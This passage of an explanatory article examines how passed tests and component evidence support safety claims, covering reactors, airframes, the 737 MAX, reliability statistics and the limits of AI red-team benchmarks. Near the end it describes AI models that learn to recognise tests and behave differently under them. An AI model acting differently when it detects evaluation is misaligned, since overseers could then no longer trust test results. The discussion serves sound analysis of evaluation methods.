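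Separate tests of the two channels would not reveal a shared weakness, because each channel fails once in 1,000 demands with or without one. Even if both were tested together, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no common-cause failure in 1,000 demands. Engineers therefore look for shared causes directly, by checking whether the channels run through the same room, draw on the same power supply or depend on the same maintenance procedure.

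At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, either of two circuit breakers could shut down the reactor by opening. On 25 February 1983, neither opened when the protection system sent its signal, and an operator had to shut the reactor down by hand. Investigators then discovered that both breakers had also failed three days earlier without anyone noticing. The same type of part, poorly maintained, had stuck in each breaker.

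Using different designs for the two channels helps, though by less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students had independently written 27 programs to the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran a million test cases and found that different programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs were difficult for many of the students. Because these were student programs for a single problem, other engineers cannot use the results to estimate what fraction of failures their own channels will share. But the results show that using separate teams is not enough to justify multiplying the failure rates.

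### Building up to a full airframe

Aircraft engineers check whether component results add up by testing at several levels, which they call the building-block approach. This approach is especially important for composite structures, whose strength depends on how the manufacturer lays up and joins the material.

| Level | Typical specimen | What engineers can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Coupon | A small strip of material | Basic strength, variation between specimens, effects of heat and moisture |
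| Element | A joint, or a short length of stiffened skin | How a common structural feature carries load and fails |
| Sub-component | A large panel or a section of a wing | How neighbouring parts share load and buckle together |
| Full scale | A complete wing or airframe | How load spreads through the complete structure |

At each level, engineers use results from smaller specimens to predict how the next specimen will behave, then test it. A wrong prediction may reveal an interaction they had missed.

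Strength tests may use thousands of coupons but only one full-scale airframe. Engineers can soak and heat coupons to match the worst conditions in service, but they usually test the airframe dry and at room temperature, so they have to use the coupon results to account for the effects of heat and moisture on the airframe. Suppose hot, moist coupons have 80% of the strength of dry ones at room temperature. To represent ultimate load (1.5 times the limit load) in hot, moist conditions, the dry airframe would have to withstand 1.5 / 0.8, or 1.875, times the limit load. Alternatively, engineers can test at the normal ultimate load and correct the result by analysis.

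Either way, they assume the structure loses strength in the same proportion as the coupon. That may be wrong if heat and moisture change how the structure fails. If the wing also has metal fittings, the higher test load may break a fitting that would have survived in service, and the applicant would then have to explain a failure caused by the correction.

Full-scale tests can reveal problems that lower-level tests did not. In 2009, Boeing postponed the first flight of the 787 after a full-scale test showed that the joint between wing and fuselage needed reinforcement. The company had already tested many smaller specimens.

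### Separate processes and whole reactors

Reactor engineers cannot test a set of full-size plants by breaking their main coolant pipes, so they use separate-effects tests and integral tests. A separate-effects test examines one component or physical process on its own. For example, engineers might pump water past electrically heated rods to measure how well it cools them. In an integral test, the main parts of a reactor system act together, often at reduced scale. These parts might include the heated core, pumps, steam generators and emergency cooling. The disputed Semiscale tests were integral tests.

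Engineers use computer codes to predict the plant's behavior from these tests. A code divides the reactor into many small volumes and calculates how mass, momentum and energy move between them. Engineers derive its formulas for processes such as boiling and friction largely from separate-effects tests. They then simulate an integral test with the code and compare the results with the measurements. If the two agree well enough, they apply the code to the full-size plant. The integral test is therefore direct evidence about the code, and the claim about the plant depends on the code remaining accurate at a larger scale.

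A code can also match an integral test because two errors cancel. If it overestimates both the water leaving through a break and the water arriving from the emergency system, it may predict the right water level. In a plant with different proportions, the errors may no longer cancel. Separate-effects tests help reveal such errors because they check each process individually.

The AP600, a Westinghouse reactor, relies on gravity and natural circulation for emergency cooling. Engineers studied its main features in separate tests and ran integral tests in several facilities. A facility in Italy had the full height and pressure of the plant but about 1/395 of its volume. Another, at Oregon State University, had a quarter of the height and 1/192 of the volume, and ran at low pressure. Each facility distorted something the other reproduced better. The NRC certified the design in 1999 without a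 full-size prototype.

### Why a small model can mislead

An accurate scale model can still behave differently from the original because areas and volumes shrink at different rates. A cubic tank of hot water measuring 10 metres on each side holds 1,000 cubic metres and has 600 square metres of surface, or 0.6 square metres per cubic metre. A one-tenth scale copy holds 1 cubic metre and has 6 square metres of surface, ten times as much per cubic metre. If both tanks lose heat at the same rate per square metre, the model cools ten times as fast.

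Engineers call this kind of difference scaling distortion. In a reactor test, it can make the design look safer or less safe than it is. If the design relies on losing heat through the walls, the small model overstates the cooling. If a pipe breaks while the walls are hot, the model's walls have more area to heat each cubic metre of water, and its coolant may boil off faster than the plant's would. The direction of the error depends on the accident, so an engineer cannot correct every small-scale result by the same factor.

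Changing the model's shape to correct one distortion introduces another. Engineers can preserve the effect of gravity by keeping the full height and reducing the cross-section to 1/100. The model is then a tenth as wide, and its side walls again have ten times as much area per cubic metre of water. Engineers can insulate or heat the walls to compensate, but that correction also needs checking.

### What US rules require of a new reactor

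Section 50.43(e) of the NRC's rules makes the problem of composition a legal requirement. It belongs to Part 50 of the federal code, which the eCFR publishes online in a continuously updated but unofficial edition. The section applies to designs that differ significantly from light-water reactors licensed before 1997, and to those that use simplified, passive or other innovative means to perform their safety functions. An applicant may satisfy it by showing three things:

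- Each safety feature performs as it should.
- Interdependent effects among the safety features are acceptable.
- Enough data exist to assess the tools of analysis over a sufficient range of normal operation, transients (temporary disturbances) and specified accidents, including equilibrium core conditions.

A reactor approaches equilibrium core conditions after several refuellings, when its mixture of fresh and used fuel settles into a repeating pattern. A new reactor's first months of operation may therefore be poor evidence of how it will behave later.

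Under the rule, the applicant can use analysis, appropriate test programmes, experience or a combination for both the individual features and their interdependent effects. The applicant has to address interactions but does not necessarily have to test them. An analysis made before anyone has seen two features act together may omit how they interact, so the third requirement, for data to check the analytical tools, is very important.

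The alternative is acceptable testing of a prototype plant over the same range of conditions. The eCFR defines a prototype plant as one similar to the first or standard plant "in all features and size", though it may have extra safety features to protect people during the tests. The NRC may also restrict its location or operation. These precautions are reasonable, but they can make the prototype less representative. If the prototype has an additional cooling system, for example, the applicant must show that this did not produce the favourable result. A prototype is also only one plant, and testers can subject it to only some of the accidents it is meant to survive.

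### The steps for validating a reactor model

The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.203 sets out 20 steps, in four groups, for developing and assessing an evaluation model. An evaluation model is the set of codes, assumptions and procedures that an applicant uses to calculate what happens in a transient or accident.

| Steps | Purpose | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Decide what the model must do | Specify the accident and type of plant; choose measures of safety; identify the components and processes to model; rank them by importance |
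| 5–9 | Assemble the test evidence | Set objectives; analyse scaling; collect or run separate-effects and integral tests; evaluate distortions; estimate experimental uncertainty |
| 10–12 | Build the model | Plan the work; set the model's structure; develop or adopt formulas for individual processes |
| 13–20 | Assess the model | Check the formulas, then the integrated model, against data and at different scales; estimate bias and uncertainty |

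The developer then decides whether the model is adequate or needs more work. One measure of safety is the highest temperature the metal cladding around the fuel reaches in an accident.

In steps 13 to 15, developers assess the model from the bottom up, checking whether each formula suits the physical process, matches the data and applies at the scale of the plant. In steps 16 to 19, they assess it from the top down, checking whether the combined model represents the components and their interactions. They must do the second assessment even if every formula passes the first.

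The ranking in step 4 depends heavily on expert judgement. If the experts leave out an important process or rank it too low, the developers may never collect the data that would reveal the mistake. Integral tests offer some protection because a neglected process may still occur in the test facility and affect the results, but they cannot help if the facility also leaves that process out.

The NRC (2006) wrote the guide for developers and a companion review plan for its own staff. Under the plan, reviewers examine documentation of the model, the choice of accident scenarios, the assessment of the code and the uncertainty analysis. After industry complained about the burden, the NRC staff added a graded approach for small changes to approved methods, and the NRC's reactor safeguards committee agreed. This saves work when a change really is small, but someone has to judge that it is small before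 the full assessment that might show otherwise.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's assessment of the 737 MAX illustrates how a test of one function can leave out the conditions in which people encounter it. The airplane's new flight control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two airplanes. On both flights, a wrong reading from one sensor had activated MCAS.

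Boeing had considered unintended activation in its functional hazard assessment, which classifies how serious it would be if each function of a system failed or acted at the wrong time. It rated this event "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognize the unwanted movement and counter it with the controls, trim and known procedures.

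*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019) examined how Boeing had checked that assumption. In the simulator, Boeing had moved the stabilizer as MCAS would. The test pilots could feel heavier control forces, see the trim wheel turning and notice the nose dropping. But Boeing had not simulated the sensor fault that could cause the movement.

In the airplane, the same fault could also set off alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings, along with the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Pilots might have to work out whether the airplane was stalling and which instruments to believe while MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The NTSB found that neither the simulator tests nor the stabilizer safety assessment it reviewed had included these effects. Dana Schulze, an NTSB official, told reporters that Boeing had not evaluated the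 "actual scenario" of the crashes in the simulator, according to a Reuters story republished by Air101 (2019).

Boeing told the investigators that it had focused on how pilots responded to uncommanded MCAS operation, whatever the cause. One simulation can cover several faults that move the stabilizer in the same way, but only if none of them has other effects that change how pilots respond. Boeing simulated the movement without its cause, so the simulation left out the workload that the cause would have added.

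Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, described a gap between the assumptions used to certify the airplane and the experience of crews facing several alarms at once. He also said that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions in the two crashes, so it does not establish how much the alerts contributed to either one. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, another crew in the same airplane faced a similar fault, switched off the electric stabilizer trim and landed safely. Some pilots could therefore manage the emergency, but the certification argument depended on trained crews doing so reliably.

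The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. One was to require Boeing to consider the effect of all possible flight deck alerts and indications wherever its 737 MAX safety assessments had assumed that pilots would act immediately and appropriately. Another was to extend this requirement to other transport airplanes with US type certificates.

### Safety as a property of the system

Leveson, who helped run the experiment on independently written programs, makes a broader objection to inferring a system's safety from component results in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She argues that safety is a property of the system that emerges from how its components, operators and organisation interact. A closed valve may be safe if it holds back a poisonous gas but dangerous if it holds back cooling water, and nobody can determine which by testing the valve alone. Making the valve more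 reliable doesn't help if the system closes it at the wrong time.

Leveson therefore starts from the hazards of the whole system and works down to the constraints that each part must satisfy. For the 737 MAX, an analyst might start with the hazard that the airplane pitches down near the ground, then ask how sensors, software and pilots could combine to cause it. The alerts belong in that analysis from the beginning because they affect what the pilots do.

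Defenders of modular certification reply that engineers can often certify components separately if they control the interfaces. The computer scientist John Rushby set out conditions for this in avionics in 2002. Engineers must specify what each component guarantees and what it assumes about its surroundings, and the system's architecture must keep a fault in one component from interfering with others in ways they haven't planned for. Assessors can then check that one component's guarantees satisfy another's assumptions.

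US aviation regulation already works partly this way. An engine has its own type certificate, but the manufacturer's installation instructions must define the engine's physical and functional interfaces with the aircraft. If the engine relies on parts outside its own design, the instructions must also specify the interface conditions and reliability required of those parts. The airplane manufacturer can use the engine's certificate but still has to show that the installation complies.

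Rushby and Leveson disagree less than they first appear to, since modular certification also requires system-level work on interfaces. The hard part is identifying and controlling every interaction that matters. Engineers have a good chance of doing this with an electrical connector, where they can specify the voltage, current and temperature and enforce the limits. A pilot's response to several simultaneous warnings is harder to specify, and no architecture can enforce it, so component evidence deserves less weight there.

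### Reactors already tested by other departments

The United States is now deciding how much one agency may rely on tests of a complete reactor conducted under another agency's authority. In Executive Order 14300 of 23 May 2025, President Trump told the NRC to create an expedited pathway for designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) had tested and that had been shown to function safely. The NRC was to review only the risks that might arise from new uses, not those the departments had already addressed.

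The NRC and the Department of Energy signed an agreement along these lines in October 2025. Camacho (2025) reported in *Nuclear regulator signs on to streamlined reactor licensing* that some scientists and former regulators warned that the plans could endanger public health. The NRC (2026) then proposed a rule on 2 April, expecting to save money by not repeating technical reviews that the departments had already done, where those reviews covered the same issues.

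The proposed wording would have weakened the requirement to address interactions. The NRC proposed the new option in § 50.43(e) as an alternative to both the component-and-analysis route and the prototype route. The application would have had to include "consideration of relevant information" from a previously authorized and tested design and identify how that authorization satisfied NRC regulations. Read literally, this option did not separately require the applicant to show that interdependent effects were acceptable or that testing had covered a sufficient range of conditions. Other NRC requirements would still have applied. In Part 53, a newer licensing framework, the proposal kept the explicit requirement to consider interdependent effects throughout the plant.

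The proposal drew 136 distinct comments, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. Supporters, including the reactor companies Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, called the existing licensing routes slow and expensive, as FedScoop reported in *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. Opponents worried about independent civilian oversight, classified data, and differences in acceptable risk and containment. The campaign groups Beyond Nuclear and NIRS (2026) argued that the proposal conflicted with the Atomic Energy Act and other laws, and that an executive order could not excuse the NRC from following them.

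In its final rule, the NRC moved the option to a new § 50.43(f) and made it a way to provide the demonstration that § 50.43(e) requires. Applicants must identify how the earlier authorization satisfies NRC regulations, including § 50.43(e). They must also address changes in the design, its functions, hazards, site or underlying safety assumptions. The agency told commenters that it would still conduct an independent review and that the rule did not alter the underlying requirements.

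The NRC finalized the rule in autumn 2026, to take effect 30 days after publication in the Federal Register. The rule's accompanying voluntary guidance took effect on 23 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). On that date the NRC described the rule as "being published separately".

The final version is much easier to defend, because a successful demonstration of a complete reactor tests its pumps, controls and fuel together, which component tests cannot do. But suppose the reactor ran for one year as a single unit on a remote government site, and a company wants to build four units beside a chemical works and run them for decades. The commercial plant adds an outside explosion hazard, older fuel and possibly equipment that all four units share. Some of these changes could also alter risks that the department had already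 addressed. For instance, a cooling system that worked with young fuel may have less margin as the fuel ages, and a reviewer who looked only for new risks could miss this.

The duty to address changed safety assumptions gives the NRC grounds to reopen such a question if its staff recognize the change. FedScoop reported above-normal attrition at the agency and a White House proposal to cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs. In May 2026, Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing that the NRC had lost some of its most senior and experienced people. The NRC also moved in November to limit its reactor safeguards committee to reviews the agency considers legally required and to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, as The Vanguard USA reported in *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). A familiar reactor in a new setting might not look novel until someone examines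 how the setting affects it.

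## How much untested operation a set of passed tests can cover

A company might build exact copies of a reactor that ran safely for a year on a government site, and run them in the same conditions. The regulator would still have to judge how much later operation that year can support. By the usual statistical standard, a year without an accident rules out only accident rates above about three a year.

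### The bound from tests without a failure

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of demands, where a demand is an occasion on which it must act, such as a signal to shut down a reactor. It passes a single test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Engineers who want 95% confidence choose n so that a system with failure probability p would have only a 5% chance of passing every test:

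n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For one failure in 1,000 demands, ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) is about 2,994.2, so the engineers need 2,995 tests without a failure. A thousand tests would be too few, because a system that fails on average once in 1,000 demands has a 37% chance of passing them all. When p is small, the formula gives about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three.

For a system that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of demands. If the system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when t is about 3/λ. To show a rate below one failure in a billion hours, an applicant would therefore need about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take some 340,000 years with a single system or 340 years with a thousand copies running at the same time.

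The 95% is the chance that a system exactly at the limit would fail at least one of the tests, not the chance that the system is good enough. If the engineers plan in advance to tolerate one failure, they need about 4,740 tests instead of 2,995 to support the same bound.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats the tests as independent. If a tester runs ten nearly identical versions of each of 300 situations, the 3,000 results may carry little more information than 300 would.

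Using passed tests to predict untested operation assumes that the system stays the same. When programmers repair a fault, they create a new version, and it was the old version that passed the earlier tests. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a repair may introduce a new fault of any severity. They think the only way to become confident that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

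The tests must also follow the operational profile, a description of the conditions a system meets in use and how often each occurs. Engineers draw test cases at random from this profile, so that each condition appears about as often in testing as in use. Finally, the testers must recognise every failure when it happens. This has become more of a problem as computers have grown cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that engineers could now simulate enormous numbers of tests, which made doubts about the test equipment and the checking of results more important.

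A gap in the operational profile can ruin the bound. Suppose the tests cover 80% of use and show that the system fails there at most once in 1,000 demands. Without evidence about the other 20%, the engineers have to allow for failure on every demand in it:

0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2008

The overall bound is about 0.2, or 200 times the bound for the tested part. Ten times as many tests in the same 80% would lower it only from 0.2008 to about 0.2001. Engineers can lower it far more by analyzing the untested part. If they can show that the system fails there at most once in 100 demands, the overall bound falls to 0.0028. The untested part then accounts for about 70% of that bound, so the regulator should spend most of its time on that analysis.

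### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Butler and Finelli of NASA looked for ways around this arithmetic in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and found none that would work for flight controls. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one failure in a billion hours. At the target rate, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see the first failure if they ran one copy of the system, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

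Butler and Finelli used data from six experimental programs to examine whether programmers could save time by measuring how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs, then extending the trend. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. For software that handles ten inputs a second, the trend would reach the target failure rate after 23 repairs. But the last bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the final one would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

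Developers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that the majority agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Knight and Leveson's experiment had already cast doubt on independence, and Butler and Finelli showed that testers could not establish it by experiment. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, even though joint failures would be hundreds of times more frequent than if failures were independent.

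Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that act rarely and are quick to test. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers would wait only about 1.3 years for the first failure at the same target rate. The exception does not apply to flight controls, which process inputs continuously.

Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion in the same year by asking what a rational observer should believe after a test with no failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, after 1,000 hours without a failure there is an even chance that the system will run for another 1,000 without one. An observer who needs an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only 1,000, must essentially believe before the test begins that the system is that reliable.

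They also doubted that a good development record could justify such a belief. Suppose a company has used the same method on ten projects and all ten met their reliability targets. Starting from ignorance, the observer should put the chance that the next project fails at 1 in 12. Even this assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

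The one-in-a-billion target is still reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a system meeting it would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an airliner has many such systems. Software may even achieve the target, but nobody can know this before the aircraft have flown for a very long time.

### How far a self-driving car would have to drive

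Cars have a much less demanding target because they are compared with human drivers, who kill people fairly often. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

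That is the most favourable case, since real cars will have some fatal crashes. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%, the developer would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are easier to test for because they are more common. There are about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would support a claim that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that. A developer can therefore have good evidence about injuries and almost none about deaths from the same test drives.

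These distances also depend on the operational profile. Miles driven on dry suburban roads do not support a claim about safety in snow, and earlier miles may no longer count after a large software update. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need methods besides driving, and that regulators should write rules designed to change with the technology.

### Adding engineering evidence to the tests

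Most engineers judge a system by more than its tests. They also review the design, analyse the code and look at how the developer works. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with test results. An assessor first uses the evidence to assign probabilities to possible failure rates, called a prior, then updates them with the test results.

In practice, assessors struggle to describe a complete prior. At the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, the safety case originally required the software-based protection system to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. At one stage people seemed to reason that if they were fairly confident of one in 10,000, they could safely treat one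 in 1,000 as the true value.

Bishop and colleagues worked out when such reasoning is valid. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires the assessor to state only one belief, such as 99% confidence that the system fails on fewer than 5 in 10,000 demands. Many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the worst prediction.

Before any testing, the worst case is that the system fails on exactly 0.0005 of demands if the assessor is right, and on every demand if the assessor is wrong. The probability of failure on the next demand is then:

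0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495

So the remaining 1% of doubt contributes about 20 times as much as the claim itself. To justify a claim of one in 1,000 from belief alone, as at Sizewell B, an assessor would need to be 99.91% confident in a claim of one in 10,000.

A few successful tests greatly reduce this, because a system that fails on every demand cannot pass even one. After 50 tests without a failure, the worst case drops from 0.010495 to 0.000573. This lower figure depends more on the engineering evidence behind the prior than on the tests, which mainly remove the possibility that the system is very unreliable. An assessor who began by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely would need about 1,740 successful tests to reach the same figure.

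The result is therefore only as reliable as the prior. If the assessor is 90% confident instead of 99%, the same 50 tests give a worst case of about 0.0013, more than twice the figure at 99%. Few people can reliably tell whether their own confidence is 90% or 99%. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that experts are poor at estimating very small probabilities, and Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that strong priors need a scientific foundation that claims for development methods usually lack. An assessor who has already seen some of the test results must also avoid counting them twice, once in the prior and again in the update.

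The method can also be too cautious. However many tests the system passes, the worst case in this example never falls below 0.0005, because the assessor has given no reason to believe in a lower value. Bishop and colleagues let the assessor add a belief that the program may contain no faults, which is plausible for simple, formally verified software. If the assessor puts that chance at 50%, 1,000 successful tests bring the worst case down to about 0.0002. But the result then depends on another number that is hard to defend.

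Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that engineers they respected considered it infeasible to put probabilities on design faults and thought that trying invited self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini replied that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone writes it down, and that a calculation showing little ground for confidence is useful to a regulator. This is a good reason to state the prior, but it doesn't make any particular prior right. An applicant who chooses a prior after learning what the certificate requires deserves particular suspicion.

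*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests that may not be independent. The worst prior for predicting the next demand may not be the worst for predicting a long run of demands. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities that software will operate without failure.

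### A limit for red-team tests of AI models

The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI models. In a red-team evaluation, testers try to make a model produce harmful output, often using a fixed collection of prompts called a benchmark. In the single-author preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates what testers can conclude if the model produces no harmful output.

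Kaur compares two possibilities. Either the model responds harmfully to a fraction p of prompts, or it does so at a lower, acceptable rate, rp. In most of the worked examples r is 0.5, so the acceptable rate is half the elevated one. After n independent prompts with no harmful response, the odds that the model is the riskier one are multiplied by:

[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

AdvBench is a benchmark of 520 prompts. If the elevated rate is one in 100, a clean result multiplies the odds that a model has that rate by about 0.07, a shift of nearly 14-fold towards safety. If the elevated rate is one in 1,000, a clean result multiplies the odds by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence, because most models would pass whether or not they had the elevated rate.

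Solving the formula for n gives the number of prompts that testers need before they can claim a given shift:

| What a clean result would support | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds shift 2-fold towards safety | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model at this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds shift 10-fold towards safety | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
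| Odds shift 100-fold towards safety | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The 2,995 in this table is the number from the start of the section. The shifts in odds need relatively more prompts because the safer model also produces harmful output sometimes, so a clean result isn't certain with that model either. These figures depend on r. If the acceptable rate were a tenth of the elevated one instead of half, the 2-fold shift at one in 1,000 would take 770 prompts instead of 1,386.

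To choose a row, a regulator must decide how bad a wrong approval would be. If it judges releasing an unsafe model to be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds, it needs the 100-fold shift. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for a harm rate of one in 100 but far too few for one in 1,000. If 100,000 prompts is the most anyone can run, a clean result cannot give even a 2-fold shift for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim to know which harms are that rare, and the paper assumes its harm rates rather than measuring them.

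Kaur also compares a clean result with a single harmful output. On a 520-prompt benchmark, the single harm is the stronger evidence when the elevated rate is below about 1.3 in 1,000, and at one in 100,000 it carries 266 times as much information. Above the 1.3 in 1,000 threshold, Kaur calls the clean result stronger, but both results can favour the safer model. At an elevated rate of one in 100, testers should expect about five harmful outputs from the riskier model and two or three from the safer one, so seeing only one favours the safer model, as a clean result does. One reproduced example nearly settles whether the model can produce a particular dangerous output at all, while a clean benchmark provides very little evidence on that question.

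The independence assumption is a serious weakness for benchmarks, because they often contain many variations on one prompt. Kaur gives a standard correction. If prompts come in groups of 25 and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

Testers can also miscount by choosing the wrong unit. Anthropic reported in 2023 that its Claude 2 model had given a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response matters to them, and the published figure does not give it.

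The operational profile is harder still. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries, so the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use. They may represent deliberate attacks better, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to check against. Without an argument linking the test prompts to real ones, a clean result sets no upper limit on harm in use, just as testing 80% of demands sets no limit for the other 20%.

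Skilled testers can provide much stronger evidence of safety than a fixed benchmark. Suppose an expert's campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, it provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 benchmark prompts at a harm rate of one in 1,000. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the expert tries, because each attempt builds on the last. To estimate the 90% figure, testers must first run the campaign on a model they know to be unsafe, and Kaur found that developers almost never report such a check. The estimate will be too high if the real target behaves differently when it detects a test.

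Kaur's main advice is to do this calculation before the evaluation. A developer that plans to run 520 prompts can then see that a perfect score will support, at 95% confidence, a harm rate no higher than one in 174. If it needs to claim one in 10,000, it can redesign the test or look for other evidence. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is old, but the advice would prevent a common mistake, in which developers run whatever test fits their budget and then describe a clean result as if it supported the claim they wanted.

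### Certificates limited to the tested envelope

When an applicant cannot support the full claim, the regulator can certify the system for only the conditions that the tests covered, known as the tested envelope, and require the operator to report what happens in service. In the earlier example, certifying only the tested 80% of use would bring the bound back down from 0.2 to 0.001.

The regulator can also reduce how much depends on the system. British nuclear guidance that Littlewood and Strigini cited in 1993 barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers who needed higher reliability had to add separate protection. At Sizewell B, a review of the whole plant showed that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable for the software, partly because designers could claim higher reliability for a simpler hardware system.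 The regulators accepted that figure based on the design and analysis. After they had licensed the plant, testers ran the software through many representative demands, and the results supported the figure.

Regulators can treat early service as a continuation of the test, with fewer units and a less demanding target. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that this makes the decision an open political choice about acceptable risk, which they preferred to claiming more than the technical evidence supports. The people exposed to the system in its first years are then part of the test, and the regulator ought to say so.

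Monitoring is good at exposing large errors. The first two battery failures on the 787, which killed nobody, were enough to show that Boeing's estimate was badly wrong. Monitoring is much worse at confirming a very low failure rate. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, flies 3 million hours in total. One year without a failure supports a rate of about one failure per million hours, so the fleet would need 1,000 years without a failure to support a rate of one per billion.

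A limited certificate also works only if use stays within its limits. If 1% of use falls outside the tested envelope, the bound in the earlier example rises from 0.001 to about 0.011. An airline can keep an aircraft out of certain weather, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot can't easily list the requests it has tested and block the rest. A developer that publishes the model for anyone to download also can't withdraw it later.

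Monitoring is inadequate when the first failure would be intolerable, or when nobody notices that failure or acts on it in time. At Salem, both circuit breakers failed three days before the incident that revealed the problem. The 737 MAX stayed in service for more than four months after the Lion Air crash, until the Ethiopian Airlines crash killed another 157 people.

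## Systems that behave differently when tested

Using test results to predict how a system will behave in later use always assumes that the testing itself does not change that behaviour. Engineers rarely state this assumption for a wing, because metal bends the same way under a given load whether or not anyone is measuring it. But some products respond to signs of a test. A car that runs clean only in the laboratory would pass 3,000 laboratory tests, and any failure rate calculated from them would hold only in the laboratory.

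### Tuning, detection and inference

A product can perform differently in tests and in use for several reasons:

- Tuning to the test. The manufacturer optimises the product for the published test conditions. The product cannot detect a test, and it would do equally well for a customer who happened to reproduce those conditions. The campaign group Transport & Environment published a report on this practice in cars, known as "cycle beating", in 1998.
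- A device that detects the test. The manufacturer adds a function that looks for signs of a test and changes how the product works when it finds them.
- Inference by an AI model. In training, the model learns what tests tend to look like and can then tell them from ordinary use. Nobody has to program it to do so.

Testers can expose tuning to the test by varying the conditions. They can find a detection device by inspecting the software or by testing the product without the usual signs of a test. Inference by a model that it is being tested is harder to rule out, because the model may respond to cues the testers haven't noticed, and no specific line of code does the detecting.

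### Volkswagen's diesel cars

For decades, regulators measured car exhaust in the laboratory. The car stood on rollers while a driver followed a published schedule of speeds. The fixed schedule made results comparable, but it also meant that manufacturers knew exactly what the test would be.

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, reported emissions they had measured with portable instruments while driving diesel cars on American roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm the lungs and contribute to smog, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had met the limit when tested on rollers. The excess appeared in older and newer cars with different exhaust treatment systems, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

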